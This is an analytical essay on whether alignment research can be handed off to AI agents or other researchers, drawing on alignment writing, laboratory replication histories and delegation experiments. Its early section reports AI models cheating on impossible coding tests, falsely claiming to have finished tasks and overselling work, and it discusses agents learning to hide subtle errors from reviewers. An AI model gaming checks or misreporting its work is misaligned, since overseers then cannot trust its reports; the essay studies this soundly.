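A proposer who can't judge a piece of work may still be able to judge whoever produced it. Carlsmith uses this to qualify a common argument for delegation, which Leike also made. The argument is that if people can't recognize good alignment research, human alignment research is in trouble too, since nobody who found a solution could convince anyone else. Carlsmith replies that people usually know something about a colleague besides her work, for instance that she is honestly trying to get the right answer rather than to please them. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI agent. A prize sponsor who receives an entry from a stranger also has less of it than a mentor who meets a fellow every week.

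In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer (2025) summarizes Wentworth and Yudkowsky's worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out": if people train an AI on their own confused opinions of research, it will return those opinions in a more persuasive form. He proposes grading an agent on how it reaches its conclusions, such as how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. The graders would use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrollment. Developers would then give the questions they can't answer to several agents trained in slightly different ways, and let them research and debate.

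Clymer requires only that the agents reach better conclusions than people would without them. He accepts that the plan fails if the agents care mainly about human approval. To test the plan, he would train an agent without alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the agent could rediscover. This is a good test because later work has shown which results mattered, though for the same reason it covers only problems that people managed to solve.

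The plan depends on good habits carrying over from questions that people can grade to questions they can't. A commenter objected that subtle errors are the troublesome ones, and that fixing an AI's plausible mathematics can take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle errors should find them, insofar as people can identify such errors during training. In *TASTE: can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?*, one of the benchmark's makers says it is unclear whether training on one hard-to-verify research benchmark helps with others, and suspects that models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy.

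### Judgment calls inside measurable tasks

Four researchers at UK AISI doubt that alignment research can be divided cleanly enough for a proposer to safely hand over the measurable parts and keep the rest, as Carlsmith's sorting might suggest. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place tasks on a spectrum that Leike had proposed. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. *Fuzzy* tasks lack such criteria, though many are still easy to judge. Everyone recognizes a picture of a bus, for example, even though nobody can define exactly what one looks like. The dangerous ones are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgment errs systematically, such as deciding what a test on today's model implies about a more capable one.

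Their example of a task that only looks crisp is automated red teaming, in which an AI agent searches for situations that make another model misbehave. The agent can count the failures it finds, but it also has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, whether an ambiguous response counts as misbehavior, and what to report. The proposer has therefore delegated part of the problem framing without meaning to. Someone who reads "3 failures in 10,000 trials" can't see these decisions, and different ones could have produced 300 failures.

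She will probably catch some of the resulting errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those that remain to be the ones she is worst at catching. Suppose an executor's drafts contain ten careless errors and ten subtle ones, and a reviewer catches nine of the careless errors and two of the subtle ones. After corrections, one careless error and eight subtle ones remain, so the work looks much cleaner than it is. If the executor also learns from the reviews, it learns to avoid the errors the reviewer notices and gets no feedback on the rest, even if it has no intention to deceive. Human contractors face this pressure too, but it is much stronger for an AI agent trained on human approval.

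AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. For example, an agent might save a test of a model's honesty under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Agents also produce work faster than people can read it carefully.

There is some evidence for the pressure to look good. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports from April 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), describes models that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But these errors were all caught, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current ones are fairly easy to catch, so this evidence can't show how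 many errors get past reviewers or whether human research has fewer.

### Adding up correct results

Delegation could mislead the proposer even if every executor's work were correct. She or someone else must combine the results into an overall judgment, such as the probability that a new model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence of safety but all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do.

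A hypothetical example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Ten papers each report a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so the probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten tests depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a dangerous model passes every test. The probability that the model is dangerous is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would leave it at about 9%.

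No single executor could have noticed this, because each saw only one test. UK AISI's plan to divide a safety argument into problems for outside specialists carries the same risk. Von Hippel advised dividing a project where work on one part rarely forces changes in another, but two teams that never need to talk may still rely on the same doubtful assumption. Whoever combines their results has to know which assumptions they share, and an ordinary research report may not mention them. AI agents make this harder, because copies of one model have the same training and probably miss many of the same things.

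Dividing the judgment into smaller questions helps only if people can answer those questions more reliably and then combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods of supervising AI by dividing up tasks combine the answers poorly. Relying on a few key papers would make the answers easier to combine, but then the proposer has to trust whoever chose the papers. In most sciences, later experiments expose a bad overall judgment, but in alignment the error might come to light only after someone has released a dangerous system.

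### Evidence that would bear on the dispute

Wentworth argues in part that a proposer who can't tell good work from bad can't reliably choose the good, which is close to a truism. How often proposers are in that position is an empirical question. Wentworth calls his view very testable but says testing it takes a lot of work, because it makes weak claims about many things and each needs a thorough investigation. His own experience with household goods is weak evidence, and one commenter reported the opposite, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed good points. To test the view in alignment, experts could pick published results at random, spend several weeks on each, and count the serious flaws that the original reviewers missed.

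Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that come closer to a handoff. Researchers could give an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project up to some point, and compare how it continues with what the human team did. They could also ask non-experts to judge tasks that require expertise, and measure which kinds of help bring their verdicts closer to the experts'. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers for a second team to find, which would show what kinds of error survive review. To test aggregation, researchers could have agents predict sets of related events whose outcomes are known.

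If non-experts with good assistance judged work nearly as well as experts, the client's ignorance would look curable. If the assistance made them more confident but no more accurate, Wentworth's case would be much stronger. Either way, these experiments need problems with known answers, and extending their results to the unsolved problems that the dispute is ultimately about is itself a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

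## Case studies of laboratories trying to repeat one another's work

A laboratory that tries to repeat a published experiment is working on a problem that another laboratory has already solved. The original laboratory is roughly the proposer, the laboratory repeating the work is roughly the executor, and the published paper is the brief. When the second laboratory fails at first and succeeds later, someone can often work out what the paper left out.

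### Seven British laboratories and a Canadian laser

In early 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had first operated two years earlier and kept secret. Raising the gas pressure gives a laser more power, but it also makes the electric current jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses of current too short for an arc to form and sent them across the laser instead of along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the basic version could build another in a few days.

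By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed people at all seven and later at five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or someone had moved between the two.

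The laboratories knew about some of the gaps in their papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors did the work and never enough for anyone else to repeat it. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. One scientist claimed to have always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A visitor who didn't know what to ask went home without the important details.

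Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly it opposes a change in current), which people then thought insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory spotted this only because of previous experience. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a similar case. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Circuit diagrams don't show distances, so someone with only the diagram, even though it was correct, would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead then had too much inductance for the laser to work.

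The only mistake for which Collins estimates the loss came from information the source laboratory did pass on. A later version of the laser had electrodes with a special curve. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both versions worked. If the British laboratories had talked to each other, they could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. An executor can therefore lose time trying to meet an unnecessary requirement, as well as through the omission of a necessary one from the brief.

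Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser themselves. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had a working laser of its own. This is a bad sign for any arrangement in which a funder's staff explain a researcher's problem to applicants. But contact with outsiders took up much of the experts' time. One of the laser's inventors traveled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement and said that the demand for talks and appearances had stopped development work for a full year.

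A much more detailed paper might have made some of this contact unnecessary. One later article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that decided to follow it first phoned the authors to check that the stated tolerances were correct, and after the call switched the electrodes from aluminum to graphite. Collins published before the group had finished, so he could not report whether the article and one phone call were enough.

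### Learning to make sapphire ring

For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky reported that sapphire crystals could vibrate for a very long time once set ringing, with quality factors (Q) of up to 400 million. The more slowly a vibration dies away, the higher the Q. Researchers building gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q because they add less noise, and groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat the measurement. Until the summer of 1999, none had measured a Q as high as 100 million.

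*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University learned to measure the Q of a sapphire crystal, which is higher the longer the crystal rings. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. The group had to prevent energy from leaking into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, because any leak shortens the ringing and gives a falsely low reading. In the summer of 1998, members of the group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't get a high Q on either visit. Working alone with a crystal that Checkhov had left them, the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without success. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and told them that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said.

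Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. After 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 100 million. They got a similar result with a crystal grown in America, which ruled out some Western scientists' suspicion that the Russians had depended on special crystals. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

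The group watched Checkhov work and saw that its methods differed from his in several ways. It had hung the crystals on steel piano wire, while he used fine Chinese silk, having learned in Moscow that other silks gave lower readings. Its suspensions were about as long as those planned for the full-size detectors, while Checkhov made his as short as possible so that they were less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and draw energy from it. He also pumped out the air for half as long before each trial run, which gave a poorer vacuum but left time for more attempts.

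Some of the information was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, states that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. It also has a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take this for a schematic. The Glasgow group had used a laboratory grease instead of fat. Like Naur's second compiler team, it had access to the facts but couldn't tell which to act on. The book also couldn't specify how much fat to use. The experimenters learned to judge this from the track a greased thread left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the group discovered by trial and error that only some people had suitable skin.

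The group's leader thought the most important lesson was patience. Before Checkhov's visits, the group would have been tempted to accept a figure for Q if several runs in a morning had produced it. Checkhov kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. The group had lacked his judgment about when to stop, which is hard to describe in a paper.

Contact also gave the group a reason to persevere. After a few days in Moscow, its members were convinced that the Russian results were genuine, though they had never seen a high reading. Without that conviction, they might have taken Checkhov's reply about the crystal as an excuse. Collins suggests that scientists could give readers a little of the same encouragement by reporting how hard an experiment was. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and each new sample now takes about seven runs.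 A proposer could add to any brief a similar sentence about her own failed attempts.

The result could also be obtained without the visits. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently confirmed the Russian measurements using tungsten wire. The Glasgow group also had another year of practice before it succeeded, and Collins's account is not enough to fully separate the effect of that practice from that of Checkhov's help.

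### Differences that neither laboratory had noticed

Two expert laboratories can also disagree without either having a skill that the other lacks. Mina Bissell's group in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's at Harvard could not match each other's results when they used a machine to sort human breast cells by the glow of fluorescent markers. Hines and colleagues published the episode in 2014, and PBS's *Why Should Scientific Results Be Reproducible?* retells it. When the two groups did the experiment side by side, they found that one stirred its samples vigorously while the other rocked them relatively gently. Once they had identified this difference, their results agreed. A written instruction to agitate the cells would have described both methods accurately.

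Researchers can sometimes avoid such problems by choosing a method that depends less on small details. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* reports that a slow overnight method of breaking down mouse breast tissue was easy to adopt and gave consistent results. Several faster published methods yielded very few of one type of cell that the group wanted. The group concluded that these methods were harder to use without "every bit of details from the original authors", not that they were wrong.

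Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips, whose three laboratories test whether chemicals lengthen the lives of tiny worms, had to agree on methods before they could start. Papers in this field leave out a great deal. *Applying C. elegans to the Industrial Drug Discovery Process to Slow Aging* mentions that laboratories differ in how they prepare the medium the worms live on, how long they keep it, and how they grow the bacteria the worms eat. In a 2017 commentary quoted in the University of Oregon's *UO’s Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*, the three wrote that they needed more than a year of pilot experiments and discussion "in excruciating detail". After that, they had almost eliminated systematic differences in survival between their laboratories.

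The research paper from the same project, *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (2017), covered 22 strains of worm from three species. Lithgow, Driscoll, Phillips and their co-authors found that the laboratories agreed well with one another but individual trials agreed relatively poorly. According to a later review of the program, *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, about 15% of the variation in results arose within each laboratory, possibly from factors nobody has identified. If a laboratory can't fully repeat its own work, another laboratory's results would differ somewhat from its own even if it had passed on everything it knew.

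Chance can also produce disagreements. Petrascheck and Miller (2017), in *Computational Analysis of Lifespan Experiment Reproducibility*, built a statistical model from the lifespans of 5,026 worms. They point out that treatments usually change lifespan by little compared with the natural variation among genetically identical worms in identical conditions. Two laboratories following the same method will therefore sometimes disagree about whether a chemical works. If they then look for a difference in how they worked, they will probably find one and may wrongly blame it for the disagreement.

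Laboratories that coordinate from the start can get very similar results. In *Stochasticity in Dietary Restriction-Mediated Lifespan Outcomes in Drosophila*, two laboratories studying fruit flies followed identical procedures and ordered their supplies at the same time from the same vendors. Across nearly 16,000 flies, the median lifespan was 53.7 days in one laboratory and 53.1 in the other.

### How much weight the cases can bear

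Case studies can show that a loss occurred and how it happened. The cell-sorting case does this most convincingly, because the groups traced their disagreement to one difference in handling. But during the sapphire visits, the thread, the grease, the vacuum and the group's patience all changed together, so it is harder to tell which change mattered.

These case studies can't show how often such losses occur, because people mostly write about the handoffs that went wrong. A laboratory that reproduces a result from the paper alone has little reason to publish an account of how it did so. Collins's laser study is less affected by this problem than most, because he tried to find every British laboratory building a laser. He asked each for the names of others, sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, and checked grant applications and citations. He would probably have found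 any laboratory that had succeeded from the literature alone.

But he still chose a single device, which he says was probably unusually suitable for making his point. The field was new, so scientists had not learned much of the relevant tacit knowledge during their training. Alignment research is also young, so the laser is a fairer comparison for it than for established sciences.

Projects that repeat many studies at once, such as those in cancer biology, also don't show how often repetitions fail because the original laboratory's knowledge wasn't passed on. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) points out that researchers did not choose the studies to repeat at random, and that failure rates vary widely between projects. A repetition may also fail because the original finding was false, in which case contact with the original laboratory would not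 have helped.

### Exact copies of code

Alignment researchers who work with language models have one great advantage over the laser builders: a program, unlike manual skill, can be copied exactly. The National Academies note that repeated experiments are unlikely to give identical results, whereas a repeated computation can be expected to match the original bit for bit. An executor who receives the proposer's working code, data and settings also receives the details that nobody thought to mention, as if the laser builders had received a working laser instead of the circuit diagram.

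Researchers often don't package their work well enough for others to repeat it. *Better reporting for better research* (Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues, 2015) reports that the computational biologist Phil Bourne estimated the effort of reproducing a paper from his own laboratory at 280 hours. The journal *GigaScience* needed about half a month of one person's work to reproduce the results in one of its papers, even though seven referees had tested it. Much of this work is presumably avoidable, since researchers can save code, data and software versions when they do the original work. But someone repeating the work still can't learn from good code how long to keep doubting a result, which the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov.

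The comparison with alignment is weaker in another way. The Glasgow group persevered because it believed someone had already made the measurement. A researcher working on an open alignment problem usually can't know that a solution exists, and the person who proposed the problem can't tell her whether one does.

Everyone in these cases also agreed on what counted as success. A laser either worked or it didn't, and errors in the sapphire experiment tended to lower the reading, so a high one was hard to get by accident. Missing knowledge therefore usually led to a visible failure, and people looked for the cause. But with the lie detector, an executor who doesn't know that the lies and the honest replies came from different models may get a higher score as a result, and then has no reason to call the proposer. The laboratory cases are therefore good evidence about lost context, some evidence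 about diluted judgment, and almost no evidence about misread goals.

PBS describes two cases that are closer to alignment research in this respect, because people had the same material and still disagreed about what it showed. In 1978, a study at Dow Chemical found liver tumors in 20 of 50 rats given a certain dose of dioxin, a toxic chemical. The US Environmental Protection Agency examined the same slides in 1980 and counted 29 rats with tumors. A team commissioned by the paper industry counted nine in 1990, after its seven pathologists had resorted to majority votes on what to call a tumor. In a 2015 study, 29 teams of analysts used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Working side by side would have helped the pathologists see where they disagreed, but someone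 would still have had to decide what counted as a tumor.

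## Controlled experiments in which people carried out other people's research ideas

A research project happens only once, so a case study can't show how it would have gone if other people had done it. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving ideas to strangers at random and having reviewers judge the results without knowing who proposed each idea. They can also vary how much the strangers learn about the problem before they start. Few such experiments exist, and most of the people who ran them were studying other questions, such as whether language models have good research ideas or why so many psychology experiments fail when another laboratory repeats them.

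### A hundred hours on a stranger's idea

The largest of these experiments compared ideas from people with ideas from a language model. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) used proposals from their earlier study, in which reviewers had scored the model's ideas higher than the people's. They tested whether the model's ideas would still score higher after people had carried them out. All the proposals described new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as safety, coding and mathematics, and were supposed to be feasible within three months. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

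Each executor chose some topics, and the team randomly assigned them an idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising proposal. Neither the executors nor the reviewers knew whether a person or the model had written an idea. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. On average, they had published about 15 papers, rated their familiarity with the topic at about 3 out of 5, and spent 103 hours on the project. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They owned the finished projects, and several later developed theirs into papers. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

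The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, that reviewers gave the written proposals and later the finished projects.

| Measure | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished | Change | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | -0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | -1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | -1.76 |
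| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | -0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | -1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | -0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | -1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas ended up with slightly lower scores, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance.

The scores of the human ideas matter more for handoffs. Strangers carried out these ideas, and on three of the four measures the results were almost exactly as good as reviewers had expected. But the experiment can't show whether proposers would have done better than competent strangers, because nobody carried out their own idea. The score for a proposal is only a guess that reviewers made after reading it. Suppose that proposers would have scored a point higher than the strangers did, and that reviewers tend to underestimate by a point what proposers can do with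 their own ideas. The scores would then have stayed flat, as they did, even though the handoff made the result a full point worse.

Reviewers' guesses about individual proposals were also poor. Si and colleagues found that an idea's score before execution was mostly only weakly related to its score afterward. One reviewer wrote that a proposal's success was "pretty hard to predict" and depended entirely on the experiments. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar weakness in a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that the researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the final texts rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and giving the judge access to the literature didn't prevent this. An average over 19 ideas is also imprecise, so a true change of half a point in either direction could easily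 have looked like no change.

The human ideas did lose 0.63 points on the overall score. The handoff might have caused this drop, but reviewers also had much more to criticize in a finished project than in a proposal. When they read proposals, they rarely discussed experimental design and often assumed that the method would work. When they read the papers, they noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual metrics and heavy computing requirements. Proposers who had carried out their own ideas would have faced the same criticism.

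The AI ideas offer indirect evidence about how much was lost in the handoff. The human proposers presumably knew things about their ideas that they hadn't written down, such as what they had already tried, while the model had no comparable research experience to leave out. If this unwritten knowledge had mattered a great deal, scores for the human ideas should have fallen more than scores for the AI ideas when strangers carried them out, but they fell less. This evidence is weak, because people also planned more practical experiments than the model did, and because the AI ideas started with higher scores and had further to fall.

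### What the executors were free to change

The executors could change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method. They listed every change they wanted to make, and the team checked each list. They made an average of 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas. Across all 43 projects, they changed the dataset 29 times, the language model 22 times, prompt details 20 times and the metrics 18 times. They also set technical parameters, added analyses and chose other methods to compare against.

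Some of these changes filled gaps in the brief. Prompt details made up 13 of the changes to the 19 human ideas but only 7 of the changes to the 24 AI ideas. People may have assumed that any colleague could write the prompts, while the model wrote them out. If so, the executors replaced the lost context on their own, with no visible harm to the scores.

Other changes removed something that had made a project attractive. One AI proposal described a method of adapting answers to different cultures, with native speakers and cultural experts rating the results. A reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. To save time and money, the executor used a language model as the rater instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. Executors replaced human raters in six of the AI ideas and in none of the human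 ones. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the study's conclusions.

Reviewers also rated how faithful each project was to the original idea. Projects based on human ideas scored 6.48 out of 10, and those based on AI ideas scored 6.42. These scores are nearly equal, so unfaithful execution can't explain why the AI ideas' ratings fell further. It is harder to judge whether 6.5 is a good score for a handoff, because proposers also depart from their own plans, and nobody rated how faithfully they would have carried out their own ideas.

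One executor found the assigned idea so vague that carrying it out meant inventing parts of the method, so Si and colleagues ended that project and excluded it from the results. This was reasonable in a study of where good ideas come from, since the result would have reflected the executor's idea as much as the proposer's. But it would have been one of the most informative cases for a study of handoffs. It was the only such case among the 66 people who started, and the other 22 who dropped out gave personal reasons. Vague proposals were apparently rare in this collection, whose contributors had agreed to terms for what would happen if somebody else carried out their ideas.

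The ban on changing the method also removed a part of research where the proposer's judgment may matter most. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, and that papers leave out failed attempts and the reasons for each revision. They traced eight projects with the help of their authors or from what the authors had written. In every one, a specific result or paper prompted the decisive change, which affected only one part of the idea.

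In one of these projects, researchers wanted a program that could describe a table of data in words after training on only a few hundred examples. Their first results suggested that a program can learn to copy facts out of a table from very few examples, but needs more to learn to write fluently. They realized that they could take an earlier design, which switches between writing and copying, and replace the writing half with a language model that had already learned to write. Under Si and colleagues' rules, an executor who noticed the same thing would have had to keep the original method. (Chen and colleagues imposed a similar restriction when they implemented human ideas for comparison with AI agents.) Because Si and colleagues' experiment tested how well strangers carry out a fixed plan, it couldn't show whether they would have known when to abandon it.

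Prompting research is also easy to hand over, because experiments are cheap and quick and existing benchmarks are ready to use. Si and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to ideas that need complex modeling, large-scale data collection or training.

### Whether the original researchers' advice helps

The executors in Si and colleagues' study worked from a document. Psychologists have tested whether executors do better when the people who know the problem best also advise them. These tests arose from a dispute over failed replications. When a laboratory repeats a published experiment and doesn't find the reported effect, the original authors may answer that the new team lacked the necessary expertise. This is a claim about tacit knowledge, similar to those Collins investigated in physics.

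*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to test it directly. The organizers chose a 1994 experiment on how thoughts of death affect people's opinions, because they wanted a finding that had strong support but might still depend on tricks of the trade, and they needed experts willing to help. In that experiment, American participants who had reflected on their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did.

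Twenty-one American laboratories tested more than 2,200 participants. About half, chosen at random, were told which study to repeat but had to design their own version from the published description, without expert advice. The rest followed a procedure that included modifications and informal tips from several of the original authors. This is close to the ideal experiment on handoffs, because both groups of laboratories had the same problem and only one had contact with the people who proposed it.

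Neither group found the effect, so Klein and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the advice had helped. A comparison of this kind works only if at least one group can find the effect. If the true effect is zero, laboratories with advice will measure zero even if good advice doubles the size of whatever effect they would otherwise measure. The two groups will then look the same, as they would if the advice were useless.

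There are other reasons not to read the result as evidence that advice is worthless. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have failed to capture the experts' knowledge. The laboratories also collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study at that time.

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, a co-author of the 1994 experiment, then disputed the analysis. They argued that the study's plan required at least 40 participants in each condition, and they found a significant effect when they dropped the laboratories that fell short. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalyzed the data under 45 combinations of rules for which participants and laboratories to include. Only two favored an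 effect, and only by odds of about 1.5 and 1.7 to 1.

Their reanalysis also shows that the study could reveal little about the effect of advice. In the seven larger laboratories that had received advice, the estimated effect was between 0.08 and 0.18 standard deviations, depending on which participants were included, and the highest estimate was based on 225 people. Across all 21 laboratories, the estimate was 0.01 when nearly all participants were included. People who believe expertise matters would predict a difference in this direction, but the estimates are so uncertain that all of them are compatible with zero.

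A more recent project, *Registered Replication Report*, did succeed with a related experiment. It confirmed across 22 laboratories in 11 countries that researchers can prompt people to think about death. This supports one step of the theory behind the 1994 study, but it doesn't show that such thoughts change anyone's opinion of an essay writer.

In Many Labs 5, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested expert advice on ten findings. They picked ten earlier replications whose designs had worried the original authors before data collection. Only one of the ten had found a significant effect, which gave reason to suspect that the original authors had been right. The team revised the designs, sent them to experts for formal review, and then ran both the old and revised versions in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per finding.

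The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 with the revised designs and 0.04 with the unrevised ones. The original studies had reported a median of 0.37. If the experts' objections had explained the earlier failures, the revised designs should have produced a median much closer to 0.37.

Many Labs 5 is stronger evidence than Many Labs 4 because it addressed specific objections that the original authors had raised in advance. It has a milder form of the same weakness, because the ten effects had a median of only 0.07 when all the evidence was combined, which left little effect to detect even with perfect advice. The experts also advised by reviewing a written plan, which is closer to lengthening the brief than to working side by side, as the Glasgow physicists did with Checkhov. Visits would probably help psychologists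 less, since an online questionnaire requires less manual skill than hanging a crystal from a silk thread.

Experiments like these two are rare. A review of research on making results easier to reproduce, *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, listed 69 possible measures and found no study of the effects of 52 of them.

### Thirteen ways to test one hypothesis

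Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, gave other researchers only a question, whereas the laboratories in Many Labs 4 had a published method to start from. They collected five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes, each supported by one unpublished study. They then recruited 15 research teams, with members ranging from graduate students to full professors, and up to 13 teams designed a study for each hypothesis. Most teams had no part in the original work and did not know the original researchers' methods or results.

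The briefs were research questions, each about one sentence long. One was whether people trust negotiators who make extreme first offers more than, less than or as much as those who make moderate ones. Another was whether people who judge actions by their consequences are happier or less happy than people who judge them by rules. The organizers left out the answer the original researchers expected so that nobody would design a study to confirm it.

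The project had 64 sets of materials, including the five original ones. More than 15,000 people took part in two rounds, and each was randomly assigned to one version of a study, so differences between the participants can't explain why the designs gave different results. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis on which the designs agreed best, the estimates ranged from 0.37 standard deviations in one direction to 0.26 in the other.

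Landy and colleagues found that the teams' skill in designing materials explained almost none of the variation. The teams had made different decisions about what the question left open. To study trust in negotiators, for example, one team might have people read about a stranger selling a car, and another might have them imagine receiving the offer themselves. Both designs would fit the brief. The designs differed even though the organizers had limited the possible differences by requiring every study to run as an online survey and drawing the teams from their own professional networks.

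A proposer who hands over only a question therefore also leaves the executors to decide much of how the problem is framed, and hiring better executors will not fix this. If the researcher who wanted a lie detector had asked only whether anyone can tell when a language model is lying, each team would have chosen its own lies to test. The answer could have depended heavily on that choice, as it did for Hopkins and colleagues' detectors.

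Landy and colleagues also asked other scientists to predict the result of each study from its materials and sample size. Their predictions were significantly correlated with the results, even among studies of the same hypothesis. A proposer who looked over the designs before anyone ran them might also notice which ones were likely to give different results from her own design. This would take her far less time than supervising the work.

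The variety was also useful. The researchers who proposed each of the five hypotheses had thought it sound because their own study supported it. When Landy and colleagues combined the results from all the teams, they found overall support for only two of the hypotheses. If the proposers had kept the problems and repeated their own designs, they might never have learned how much their findings depended on those designs.

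### Ten minutes each on a mathematics problem

A handoff can also happen partway through a project, between people who each see only part of it. Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied how far a group can get with a difficult task when no member knows much about the whole. This matters for alignment because some proposals for supervising powerful AI systems depend on splitting up work this way.

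In late 2018, Ought ran relays on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that people solve by writing programs. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left the code and a page of notes to the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they made 281 attempts at 40 problems over about 47 hours, solving four of the problems.

That is about 70 minutes per problem on average, and the organizers thought that one of their players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. The comparison is only suggestive, because some problems got far less time than others, some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, and Ought ran no matching group of solo players. Newcomers also needed several attempts to understand that they should help the next player rather than try to get as far as possible themselves.

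Handing over worked best when the next step was a self-contained task. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers where somebody had noted that the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Von Hippel recommended dividing work in this way. Players also found it useful to restate the problem in simpler terms, write checks for each finished part, and list which tasks were ready to start and which still needed clarifying.

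Players did badly when they had to reconstruct the state of the whole problem. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but was unsorted and gave no clear next step. Reading it took the full ten minutes. On another problem, a wrong line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 players. Finding it required understanding both the mathematics and the program, which was too much for ten minutes. The players were also mostly strangers, so they had little reason to trust the code they inherited.

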